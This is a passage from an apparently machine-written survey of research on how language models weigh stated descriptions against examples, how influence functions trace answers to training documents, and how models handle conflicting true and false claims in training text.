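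These results depend on the formal wording. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave the stated mean a weight of 0.18 when it had four numbers; the ideal was 0.90. When the description read "about 510, give or take 10", the weight was 1.45, so its predictions overshot the stated mean. With the informal wording, Claude Haiku 5.5 often repeated the stated mean, even after reasoning. "Give or take" doesn't specify a probability distribution, so there is no single correct answer, but people rarely include a standard deviation when they describe something.

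### When the numbers contradict the description

In the test with one wrong description in ten, the prompt included this error rate and the fact that, when the description was wrong, the mean could be any whole number from 100 to 999. Suppose the stated mean is 510, with a standard deviation of 10, and four numbers drawn with a standard deviation of 60 average 700. That average would be very unlikely if the true mean were near 510, so an ideal predictor ignores the description and answers about 700. A predictor that treats the description as 90% reliable, whatever the numbers are, would answer about 546.

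Nearly all of a doubtful description's value comes from spotting such cases. The description is worth only 0.3 examples to a predictor that never updates the 90%, compared with 5.0 for the ideal predictor. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal with reasoning, but without it they did little better than the predictor that never updates.

They could do this only because the prompt specified what would hold if the description were wrong. In another version, the warning gave a 50% chance that the description was wrong and described the mean in that case only as "unknown". With reasoning, 89% of GPT-6 Sol's answers and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's were within 2 of what a predictor with fixed trust would answer. When the prompt supplied the missing range, 90% and 98% of their answers, respectively, were within 2 of the ideal. To judge whether evidence counts against a claim, you need some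 idea of what the evidence would look like if the claim were false. A person might have assumed a plausible range, but these models mostly answered about halfway between the description and the examples.

Most prompts contain no warning. The researchers also gave the models wrong descriptions that the prompt presented as correct. When the models used reasoning, every one did worse with two numbers and a wrong description than with one number and no description. An ideal predictor that assumed the description was correct also did badly. After four numbers, its typical error was 124, compared with 35 to 64 for six models without reasoning. These six models gave correct descriptions too little weight, and the same tendency limited their errors when the descriptions were wrong.

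Another test comes closer to learning a concept. The model had to work out an office's rule for sorting messages into two folders. Each message had six properties, such as whether it asked for a payment or concerned travel. The rule required one property to be present or absent, and likewise a second, and a message went into folder A only if it met both requirements. This allows 60 possible rules. A note in the prompt might state that messages in folder A must ask for a payment, and that the other property was whether they concerned travel, which leaves two rules. But if the prompt also shows a message in folder A that doesn't ask for a payment, the note must be wrong.

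With reasoning and two sorted messages, a correct note of this kind was worth 9.9 examples to Claude Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol, compared with 11.4 for the ideal. When the note had a 50% chance of being wrong, the researchers compared the models' predictions with the ideal and with a predictor that kept its trust at 50% until the examples ruled the note out completely. Among the predictions for which updating made a difference, 99% of Haiku's and 87% of GPT-6 Sol's were closer to the ideal after four sorted messages. Without reasoning, the figure for GPT-6 Sol was 45%. So the good results with reasoning don't depend on the description being a number, though the prompt again stated exactly how reliable the note was and what would follow if it were wrong.

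### What the calculation leaves out

In the regression model, a description is either about the right task or unrelated to it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a real description may be only partly right. For example, a field guide can be accurate about a whatpu's fur but wrong about its eggs, and a reader who rejects the whole entry because of that mistake loses good information about the fur.

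An unrelated description is also fairly easy to expose, because its predictions are usually far off. Someone who wants to mislead would choose a claim that fits most of the examples a reader is likely to see. Detecting such a claim would take many more examples than the calculation suggests.

The model also assumes that the examples are unbiased. They contain random noise, but their average is right, so a reader with enough examples eventually learns the truth even if the description is wrong. Examples in human writing can be biased. Writers mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, so a reader who used those mentions to check the statement that ripe bananas are yellow would wrongly reject it, and more examples of the same kind would make the reader more confident in that mistake.

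### Why training and prompts can give different results

Meinke and Evans found that descriptions had little influence against examples, while Nguyen and colleagues found that models with reasoning gave descriptions about the right weight. These findings are compatible. Meinke and Evans tested models from 2023 or earlier, which answered without reasoning, and the models of 2026 also underused descriptions when they answered without reasoning. The studies also used different measures. A shift in log-odds shows how far a description moved a model, while effective sample size shows how much closer it brought the model to a known right answer, which doesn't exist for questions such as whether a chatbot should give advice about hips.

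We might also expect the same model to handle a disagreement differently in training than in a prompt. A prompt contains both the description and the examples word for word, so the model can compare them. The training objective rewards the model for predicting each text separately and doesn't penalise inconsistency between texts. In the refusal experiment, the descriptions stood alone and the examples were chats, so a model could predict both well by reciting "chatbots should always answer questions about hips" in one format and refusing questions about hips in the other.

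The order of the texts may matter in training too. Imran and colleagues always taught GPT-4o the description of Axolotl before training it on replies full of vowels, because earlier research suggested that a model draws out the implications of a fact better when the fact comes first. Meinke and Evans mixed descriptions and examples, so their results don't show whether a description would have more influence if the model had learned it before seeing any contrary examples.

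Reasoning might reduce the difference between training and prompts. It helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3 recall facts they had stored but couldn't retrieve directly, and a model that first recalls a description can compare it with the case at hand. But the model can't check the description against each training example, as it can with four numbers in a prompt, because it can't recall the examples one by one. It would have to rely on whatever general pattern it learned from them.

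## Which training documents stand behind a model's answer

In most of the training experiments so far, researchers planted the text themselves, so they knew where each fact came from, but nobody knows this in ordinary pretraining. When a model correctly gives Dutch as someone's native language, its training text may have included that fact, or it may have included only that he was born in Amsterdam. Researchers try to trace a model's answers back to its training documents to tell such cases apart.

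### Searching for the same words

The simplest method is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. For the largest OLMo model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds per response. It is this fast because its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase as if in a dictionary.

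OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a response that occur word for word in the training data and keeps the most unusual ones, about 23 for an average response of 458 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool retrieved documents with the same wording, and the user could look up the original web page for most of them and judge how reliable it was.

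Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the response. A model that has read a fact in many wordings may answer in a new one, which leaves nothing to match. Small edits cause the same problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* reports that in a 2026 test, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at finding the source of code passages longer than 15 tokens after the variables were renamed.

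Matches may also cluster in the less interesting parts of a response. When OLMo answered moral questions in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), 86% of the matching tokens were in its reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. A decision is presumably a few words long, so we can't infer much from these percentages about where it came from.

### Giving one document more weight

Influence estimation tries to measure causes directly. It estimates how the model's answer would change if training had given one document a little more weight, or none. Suppose training minimises the average loss over *N* documents, and we add a small extra weight ε to document *d*:

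$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i;\theta) + \varepsilon\, L(d;\theta)$$

Here *L*(*x*ᵢ; θ) is the loss on document *x*ᵢ with parameters θ. Setting ε to −1/*N* removes the document. Let *L*(*q*) be the loss on the answer to a question *q*, which is the negative log-probability of that answer. The influence of *d* is the rate at which this loss changes as ε moves away from zero:

$$I(d,q) = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

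The gradient ∇*L*(*d*) is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the loss on the document would rise if that parameter increased. ∇*L*(*q*) is the corresponding list for the answer. The inverse of the Hessian *H* adjusts the document's gradient. The Hessian measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and so how far the parameters can move before the loss on the other documents rises too much. The symbol ⊤ means that we then multiply the adjusted gradient and the answer's gradient entry by entry and add up the results. A negative influence means that extra weight on the document would make the answer more probable.

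Take 100 field guides, of which 70 have whatpus active at night and 30 by day. A model with a single parameter, the log-odds of "night", ends up giving "night" a probability of 0.7. The gradient is −0.3 for a "night" guide and +0.7 for a "day" guide, and the curvature is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For the answer "night", the influences are

$$-\frac{(-0.3)(-0.3)}{0.21} \approx -0.43 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{(-0.3)(0.7)}{0.21} = 1$$

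Removing a guide means setting ε to −0.01. According to the formula, the loss on "night" then rises by 0.0043 without one of the "night" guides and falls by 0.0100 without one of the "day" guides. Retraining on the remaining 99 guides gives a rise of 0.0043 and a fall of 0.0101, so the estimates are very accurate here. Removing a "day" guide changes the loss more because the model gave "day" a lower probability.

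Retraining a large model for every document is infeasible. Computing the formula exactly is also infeasible, because the Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 quintillion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied an approximation called EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces 256 trillion entries to 32 million.

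### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

*TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a given fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues did this for an entire pretraining corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages with 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and scales all the gradients to the same length, so that long passages don't dominate. The compressed gradients still filled 87 terabytes.

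For each of 5,415 facts, the researchers retrieved the ten passages that each method ranked highest and had another model judge whether any of the ten stated the fact. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model for one extra step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
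|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar (influence) | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The passages that state a fact are therefore often not the ones that change the answer most. In a smaller test on Wikipedia, even the sentences that the dataset listed as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences retrieved by TrackStar.

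The influential passages often contain a clue that would help a reader guess the answer. For the claim that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. For the claim that the Ethiopian Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, it was a biography of a different Alemayehu, who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The Dutch speaker born in Amsterdam is another such case. Other top passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast about comics for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

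Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, but many of these answers were actually correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset expected "comedian". Much more often, the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a training document contained the error.

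The extra training step is a questionable measure of what taught the model a fact, because it comes after the model has finished learning. If the model already knows the fact well, one more statement of it can't add much. The test also favours TrackStar, because a training step changes the answer roughly in proportion to how well the two gradients align, and TrackStar ranks passages by much the same thing. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to show it next.

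### Calculations draw on procedures

A model has to learn a fact such as the height of Mount Everest from its training text, but it can work out (7 − 4) × 7 without having seen the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied both kinds of question in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which covered simple arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations. Ranking the whole training set for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so the researchers used EK-FAC to rank a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens.

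The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%. They found the answers to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents that had not ranked highly.

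Documents that influenced one slope problem tended to influence the other slope problems too, though the numbers were different. Many of them contained the method. One was a JavaScript function that computes a slope, and another was a school exercise with the formula

$$\frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1}$$

Documents of this kind were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Other influential documents worked through similar calculations with different numbers. The study doesn't show how much descriptions of a procedure and examples of it each contributed.

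Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead rely on rare documents containing the exact answers, which a sample could easily miss. They consider this unlikely because the influential documents were clearly relevant, and because questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't share influential documents. It would also be odd for a model to need rare documents to subtract small numbers. These are good reasons, but only a search of the full training data could settle the question.

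### Removing the documents and training again

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence estimates by removing text and training again. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, occurred together at least ten times. For the facts the model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that contained both names, and sentences with just one of them if that name was not too common. They then trained a second model on the rest.

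Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, but this understates the effect. Of the roughly 660 facts that the first model got right, the second got 261 wrong, but it got about 160 others right that the first had missed. Some of these gains were side effects of the multiple-choice test. For instance, with the text about Warsaw gone, the model could choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The second model still got around 400 of the original facts right, perhaps because it could guess them or because the filter had missed some wordings.

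For the 261 lost facts, the researchers used a close relative of EK-FAC to find the ten most influential sentences in the original data. Only 19% contained both names, while 66% contained just one. This is partly because the scoring method favours very short texts, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." But sentences with one name may also have helped to teach the fact, and this experiment can't rule that out because it also removed many of those sentences.

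In *Rewriting History*, models learned facts less well when researchers left out the documents that mentioned both names in a fact during a stretch of training, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a simple baseline. When the researchers removed every mention of the names, the models didn't learn the facts at all. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model still gave many correct answers in Persian after researchers removed the Persian sentences that joined the two names, although it may have known some of these facts from English.

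Grammar depended more on direct examples. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether models prefer "I'm not playing anymore" to "I'm playing anymore". Their largest model chose correctly 86% of the time, but only 54% when they removed sentences with this construction from its training data. Guessing would give 50%. Few people state this rule, so the model had to learn it from use.

### How far to trust the estimates

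Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence estimates performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, training that stops before the loss has settled at a minimum, and the definition of influence, because a change in parameters need not change what a model does. Ruis and colleagues had tested this last point on a fine-tuned model by removing the most influential fine-tuning documents and training again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This supports using influence functions for fine-tuning, but the same test is much harder to run for pretraining.

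In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, including rules that sorted objects by an attribute, such as whether a vehicle had stalled. In a simpler task, the influence method EK-FAC recovered 70% of the documents that taught a fact when there was one document per fact, but only 45% when there were 50. On the attribute rules, no influence method recovered more than 32%.

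The evidence in a document is usually in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole text obscures it. The ordinary loss makes this worse. In the field guide example, the model gave "night" a probability of 0.7, so the gradient was −0.3. At a probability of 0.99, it would have been only −0.01. A document can therefore get almost no credit for a fact because the model has learned it well.

Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with one that lacks this factor, and scored each document only by its most influential tokens. This raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points for six methods. They also tested the new loss on real facts from Wikipedia, by removing the top-ranked documents, retraining the model and measuring how much its accuracy dropped. With EK-FAC, using both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Chang and colleagues used the ordinary loss at the end of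 training, so part of the gap they found between stating a fact and influencing the answer may have the same cause.

Ranking by shared words avoids this problem but can favor documents that cover the right topic and lack the relevant fact. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on an invented encyclopedia and added decoy documents on the same topics with the crucial facts removed. The best standard search method achieved a top-ten recall of 37.3%, and a scoring model trained for the task reached 52.2%.

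Influence is harder to estimate when it is spread over many documents. Removing one "night" guide lowers the probability of "night" only from 0.70 to 0.697, so no single guide seems to matter. Adding up the estimated effects of all 70 "night" guides suggests that removing them would lower the probability to about 0.49, but a model trained on only the 30 "day" guides would never answer "night". Removing a whole group of documents and retraining avoids this error, but each group requires its own training run.

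Most companies also keep their training data secret. Outsiders can trace OLMo's answers because its training data is public, and Ruis and colleagues could study Cohere's models because several of them worked there. Even with full access, tracing an answer may take too much computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore retrieves training passages with a similar meaning, and calls the result a "proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

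### Definitions, uses and concepts

Tracing gives good evidence that models use text that doesn't state the answer, such as other people's names and worked calculations. It gives less evidence about whether a model learned a concept like "moose" from definitions or from stories. The fact-tracing studies cover named people and places, where it is fairly clear which sentences state the fact. A concept has no single right answer on which to measure the loss. *Concept Influence* (2026) instead estimates a document's influence on a measure of the concept itself. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this finds the relevant training examples more directly than estimating influence on the usual loss, which tends to pick out text about generic ideas in the question.

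Even a perfect ranking would show only which documents a particular model used. A model that relied on definitions might have learned just as well from stories, and researchers can find out only by varying the training text, as Mun and colleagues did with valins and pezzdens.

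## Right and wrong answers in the same training text

Tracing can sometimes show that a model's wrong answer matches an error in its training text, but not why the model repeats that error instead of one of the many others people have written down. Many false claims also have a correction somewhere in the text, so the model has trained on both.

### Common misconceptions

The best-known test of inherited errors is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about things many people get wrong, which Lin and colleagues published in 2022. People often write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so a model that predicts their text well may repeat the claim. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that larger models tended to be less truthful in the original tests. With bananas, however, larger models moved away from the misleading counts, possibly because hardly anyone sincerely claims that most bananas are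 green, while many people sincerely state misconceptions.

Those results are out of date. Further training after pretraining reduces common misconceptions, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). A new version of TruthfulQA, available since 2025, pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come close to the human score on this version. Public leaderboards can give a different impression when they lack the strongest systems. This was presumably the case for one leaderboard in May 2026, where the best TruthfulQA score was 66.9% and came from a model with only 8 billion parameters.

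Researchers disagree about what a high score means. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations and hedging words. Without the questions, it correctly classified 68.9% of the answers as right or wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also cite an experiment in which a small language model reached 83% without the questions.

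Negation helped the classifier most, because the right answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial, such as "No, cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis". A model could therefore score well by favouring denials. Namjoo and colleagues removed the most revealing pairs until their classifier did barely better than chance, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. *HalluLens* also reports that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date.

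### Every problem solved twice

TruthfulQA can't show which errors training itself discards, because nobody knows how often each misconception and its correction appear in a model's training text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) controlled these frequencies by generating the text. He wrote a program that produced 5,000 maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution, and trained small models from scratch on only this text.

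For example, 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* simplifies to 2*x* + 15. In one version of the text, the program inserted a random error, so the second solution might end in 2*x* + 11. In another version, it applied the same false rule to every problem of a type. That rule might be *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, which turns 3(2*x* + 5) into 6*x* + 5 and gives the answer 2*x* + 5.

A model that only copies frequencies can pass a test of whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than the incorrect one. Suppose there are 12 ways to get a problem wrong, which is the average for the random errors. A model that has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 evenly among the 12 errors, about 0.042 each. The correct solution is then 12 times as probable as any single error, although the errors together are as probable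 as the correct solution.

Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with every error that his program could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{error}_i)}$$

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 12 × 0.042), or 50%. With only one error in the comparison, it would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.042), or 92%. A model that had memorised both solutions in its training text would also score 50%, because it would assign 0.5 to the correct solution, 0.5 to the error it had seen and nothing to the other eleven errors. A share above 50% is therefore evidence that the model has done more than copy its training text.

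The table shows results averaged over four training runs. The last column has only one measure because a false rule produces only one wrong solution per problem.

| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one in the text | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution won | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
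| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, 9 points more than copying would give. Pairwise comparison makes this advantage look four times as large. The result for this model size was nearly the same, 59.4%, on a second set of problems, each of which appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution.

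The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. In a related experiment, Krestnikov trained models on arithmetic without errors. The smallest model still gave the correct solution only 64.1% of the probability, compared with 99.7% for the largest. It had not learned the arithmetic well enough, so it gave some probability to wrong solutions it had never seen. This weakness could hide a small preference for correct solutions.

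All these figures are for problems from the training text. On new problems, no model with 202 million parameters or fewer gave the correct solution more than half the probability when the solutions were equally long. Models of a newer design, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, gave it 54.5% to 56.8%.

### Errors that follow a rule

When the wrong solutions followed the main consistent false rules, the models showed no preference for the correct solutions at any size. The shares of 43.5% to 48.8% are slightly below half because the wrong solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

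A plausible explanation for the difference is that a model can work out the correct solution from the problem, but has to memorise each random error separately. Correct solutions lose this advantage when the errors follow a false rule. The model can learn *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c* as easily as the correct rule, and nothing in the training text shows which rule is correct.

The same happened with text about the world. Krestnikov replaced names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". He trained models on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs. When he tested the models on both versions of new paragraphs, they assigned the original the higher probability in only 45.9% to 48.7% of cases.

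The models did favor the correct solution over one consistent wrong rule, which added a fixed number to the first product in a calculation and left the remaining steps correct. The 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution 55.6% of the probability, and the smallest model assigned it 62.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception. Consistency is therefore not always enough for an error to survive, and it remains unclear which other properties matter.

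He also tested errors that were partly predictable. Each wrong solution was off by one of ten fixed amounts. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the amount, so the model could learn the pattern. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the same set of about 17 possible errors was 43.4% with this pattern, 54.9% with random errors, and 54.8% with a selection rule too complicated for the model to learn.

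The model may have come to favour the false system, or it may only have become less certain of the correct solution, and Krestnikov didn't save the data needed to tell which. The correct solution still got 65.1% when compared only with the error that the rule selected. The problems also differed between the versions.

### Claims that did not survive

The paper's title still reflects its original thesis. Training a model to predict text is mathematically related to compressing that text. Krestnikov had argued that a model trained on both right and wrong answers favors the right ones because a single correct theory takes up less space than a collection of unrelated errors. This implied that the model should favor the right answers more strongly when the errors are more complicated. He has withdrawn that claim because his new measure explains the results of both supporting experiments without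 it.

In the first, the errors came from several false rules, chosen at random for each problem. The correct solution beat a wrong one in 47% of pairs with one rule and 79% with two. But its share of the probability when compared with all the errors together hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The win rate rose because the model divided the same amount of probability between two wrong solutions, which made each easier to beat.

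In the second, a single false rule used a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. As the table grew, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against only the error in the text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against all the errors the table could produce. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over many entries, so the error in the text gets less of it and the correct solution's share rises on the first measure.

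Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models of every size prefer correct solutions and that consistent errors do better than the truth. The remaining results come from a single-author preprint. His models are far smaller than commercial ones, nearly all the evidence is from artificial maths problems, and he makes no claims about commercial models.

In practice, a model can still answer correctly when the errors in its training text vary. It often gives its most probable answer, and varied errors split the remaining probability between them. If half of all websites give the right year for a battle and the rest give twelve different wrong years, a model that copies these frequencies will give the right year the highest probability. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their own solutions, 52.8% were correct after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on a consistent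 false rule.

### How often a claim appears

In all these experiments, half of the solutions were correct. Models favour the correct solution much less often when consistent errors are in the majority. Krestnikov's smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions in the training text were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were false. One false rule gives only one wrong solution per problem, so splitting can't have affected these figures.

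Random errors are much less effective at misleading a model. When each problem came with one correct solution and four containing different random errors, a model that simply matched the frequencies in its training text would have given the correct solution a probability of 20%. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%, or 31.4% when all the solutions to a problem were equally long.

For facts about the world, researchers usually count how often two names, such as a person and a birthplace, occur together. Kang and Choi (2023, cited in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, 2024) studied how this affects factual knowledge. Counts alone can't show what causes a model to know a fact, so *Rewriting History* tested the effect by changing the training text. The researchers replaced documents that did not mention both names with documents that did, then repeated part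 of the training. Accuracy on the chosen facts rose above its original level in all cases, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

That experiment shows that more mentions help a model learn a fact, but it didn't test a true claim against a competing false one. The number of mentions also doesn't show whether a hundred people checked a claim or just copied it. The Pangolin experiments suggest that exact copies teach a model less than varied wordings, but people who believe the same rumour also put it in their own words.

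### Tags that mark a reliable source

The wording of a claim sometimes reveals where it comes from, so a model could learn to rely more on sources that usually agree with the rest of its training text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first version 2023). They used meaningless tags in place of real sources because a model might already have associations with real ones.

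The researchers gave 4,000 famous people random strings of letters as aliases. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" has the tag "qwerty" and means that xyz is Cleopatra. The researchers fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages.

In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and question-answer pairs, each in a separate document. For 1,000 people, the definition carried the first tag and was right, so the answers about xyz would describe a queen. For another 1,000, the definition carried the second tag and was wrong. For example, it might define abc as Socrates when the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. The model trained on five questions about each person, and the researchers kept a sixth for testing.

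Two control groups of 400 people had questions but no definitions, one with aliases and one with the real names. Right definitions improved the model's answers to the sixth question compared with aliases without definitions, while wrong definitions made them slightly worse. The model had therefore learned some of the unreliable claims too, even though they didn't help it predict the answers in its training text.

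In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, 320 with each tag. This time all the definitions were right, so nothing rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. It learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. But when the researchers asked about the new people, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second without any special training method.

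The paper describes the differences as "small but significant" and charts them as averages over 20 runs. The differences were larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of these questions right overall.

Two further controls help to interpret the result. The model answered some questions correctly even about aliases for which it had seen neither a definition nor a question, because some answers, such as a person's gender, are easy to guess. Other definitions carried a third tag that was absent from the first stage. On the direct question about names, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one, which is hard to explain if it had simply learned to trust reliable sources. It may have learned to discount the unreliable source, but that doesn't explain why it did worse with the reliable tag than with the unknown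 one. The researchers have no explanation either. In runs that combined both stages, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unknown one.

### When the tag outweighs the evidence

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested less informative tags. When both tags were right half the time, the tags had no effect, and the model absorbed definitions more when they fitted the answers. When the first tag was right 95% of the time and the second was wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the first tag's wrong definitions more than the second tag's right ones. The usual reliability of a source therefore outweighed contrary evidence in the training text about a particular claim.

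The effect first became noticeable in Pythia at 1 billion parameters. When the name came before the alias, accuracy on the direct question was very poor and the tags made no difference, as expected from the reversal curse. A small model trained from scratch on lists of numbers also showed a weak effect, so the effect doesn't require knowledge from pretraining.

The difference has two main explanations. The model may store all definitions alike and look up the tag when it answers a question, or the tag may affect what the model learns from a definition. To test the first explanation, the researchers trained a probe on the model's activations while the model answered questions about an alias. The probe couldn't identify which tag the alias's definition had carried, so the model is unlikely to look up the tag at that point.

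To examine the second explanation, they compared gradients, as influence methods do. After the first stage, the gradients for new definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with those for the matching questions, so a training step on such a definition should also improve the answers to those questions. This fits the results, but it isn't clear why the first stage aligned the gradients.

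The tags may have come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". If so, ordinary negation might work as well. In a side experiment without the first stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model absorbed the "is" definitions better than the "is not" definitions when asked for the name, but not when asked about attributes such as nationality.

### Newspapers, novels and bad spelling

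Real sources seldom carry a tag, but they differ in style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether models already use style as a cue. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts, such as different birthplaces and universities. Each set appeared in five short biographies, with a different style for each set. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on all the biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to the two versions of each fact in a plain sentence. In the table, 50% means no preference.

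| Styles in conflict | Facts for which the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

Each side has only one version of a fact, so splitting is less of a problem here than in the maths experiments. The preference for formal text is moderate on average and varies by type of fact. The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel version for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. The preference remained when Li and colleagues wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so the resemblance between the plain test sentences and newspapers does not fully explain it.

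Three other models, two of them trained mainly on Chinese, showed preferences in the same direction. The scores for newspapers over social media ranged from 57.2% to 77.3%. In the Pythia family, larger models had a stronger preference for newspapers.

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest. To test this, they attributed claims about people to invented newspapers from two groups. For some people, nine further biographies supported the first group's claim and only one supported the second group's. For the other people, each claim appeared once, with no further support. The model came to prefer the first group's claims even for the people whose claims had no further support. When the further biographies supported both groups equally, it had no clear preference.

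The same method changed the model's preference between real styles. Giving newspapers and novels equal support removed the preference for newspapers, and nine-to-one support for novels reversed it. This suggests that the model favored formal style because that style predicts agreement, which is only a rough guide to truth. Websites that support each other's false claims would gain credibility in the same way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings.

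Neither study changed the text of a large pretraining run, and both used text with a high concentration of invented facts. Their evidence of trust consisted of small differences in probability or accuracy. Later experiments vary the credibility of a source more directly, using machine-written documents that all support one false claim. Real misleading posts are a harder case because they can mislead without containing a false sentence.

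### Errors that no document contains

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that a model would make errors even if every training document were true. They compare writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true, which seems easier.

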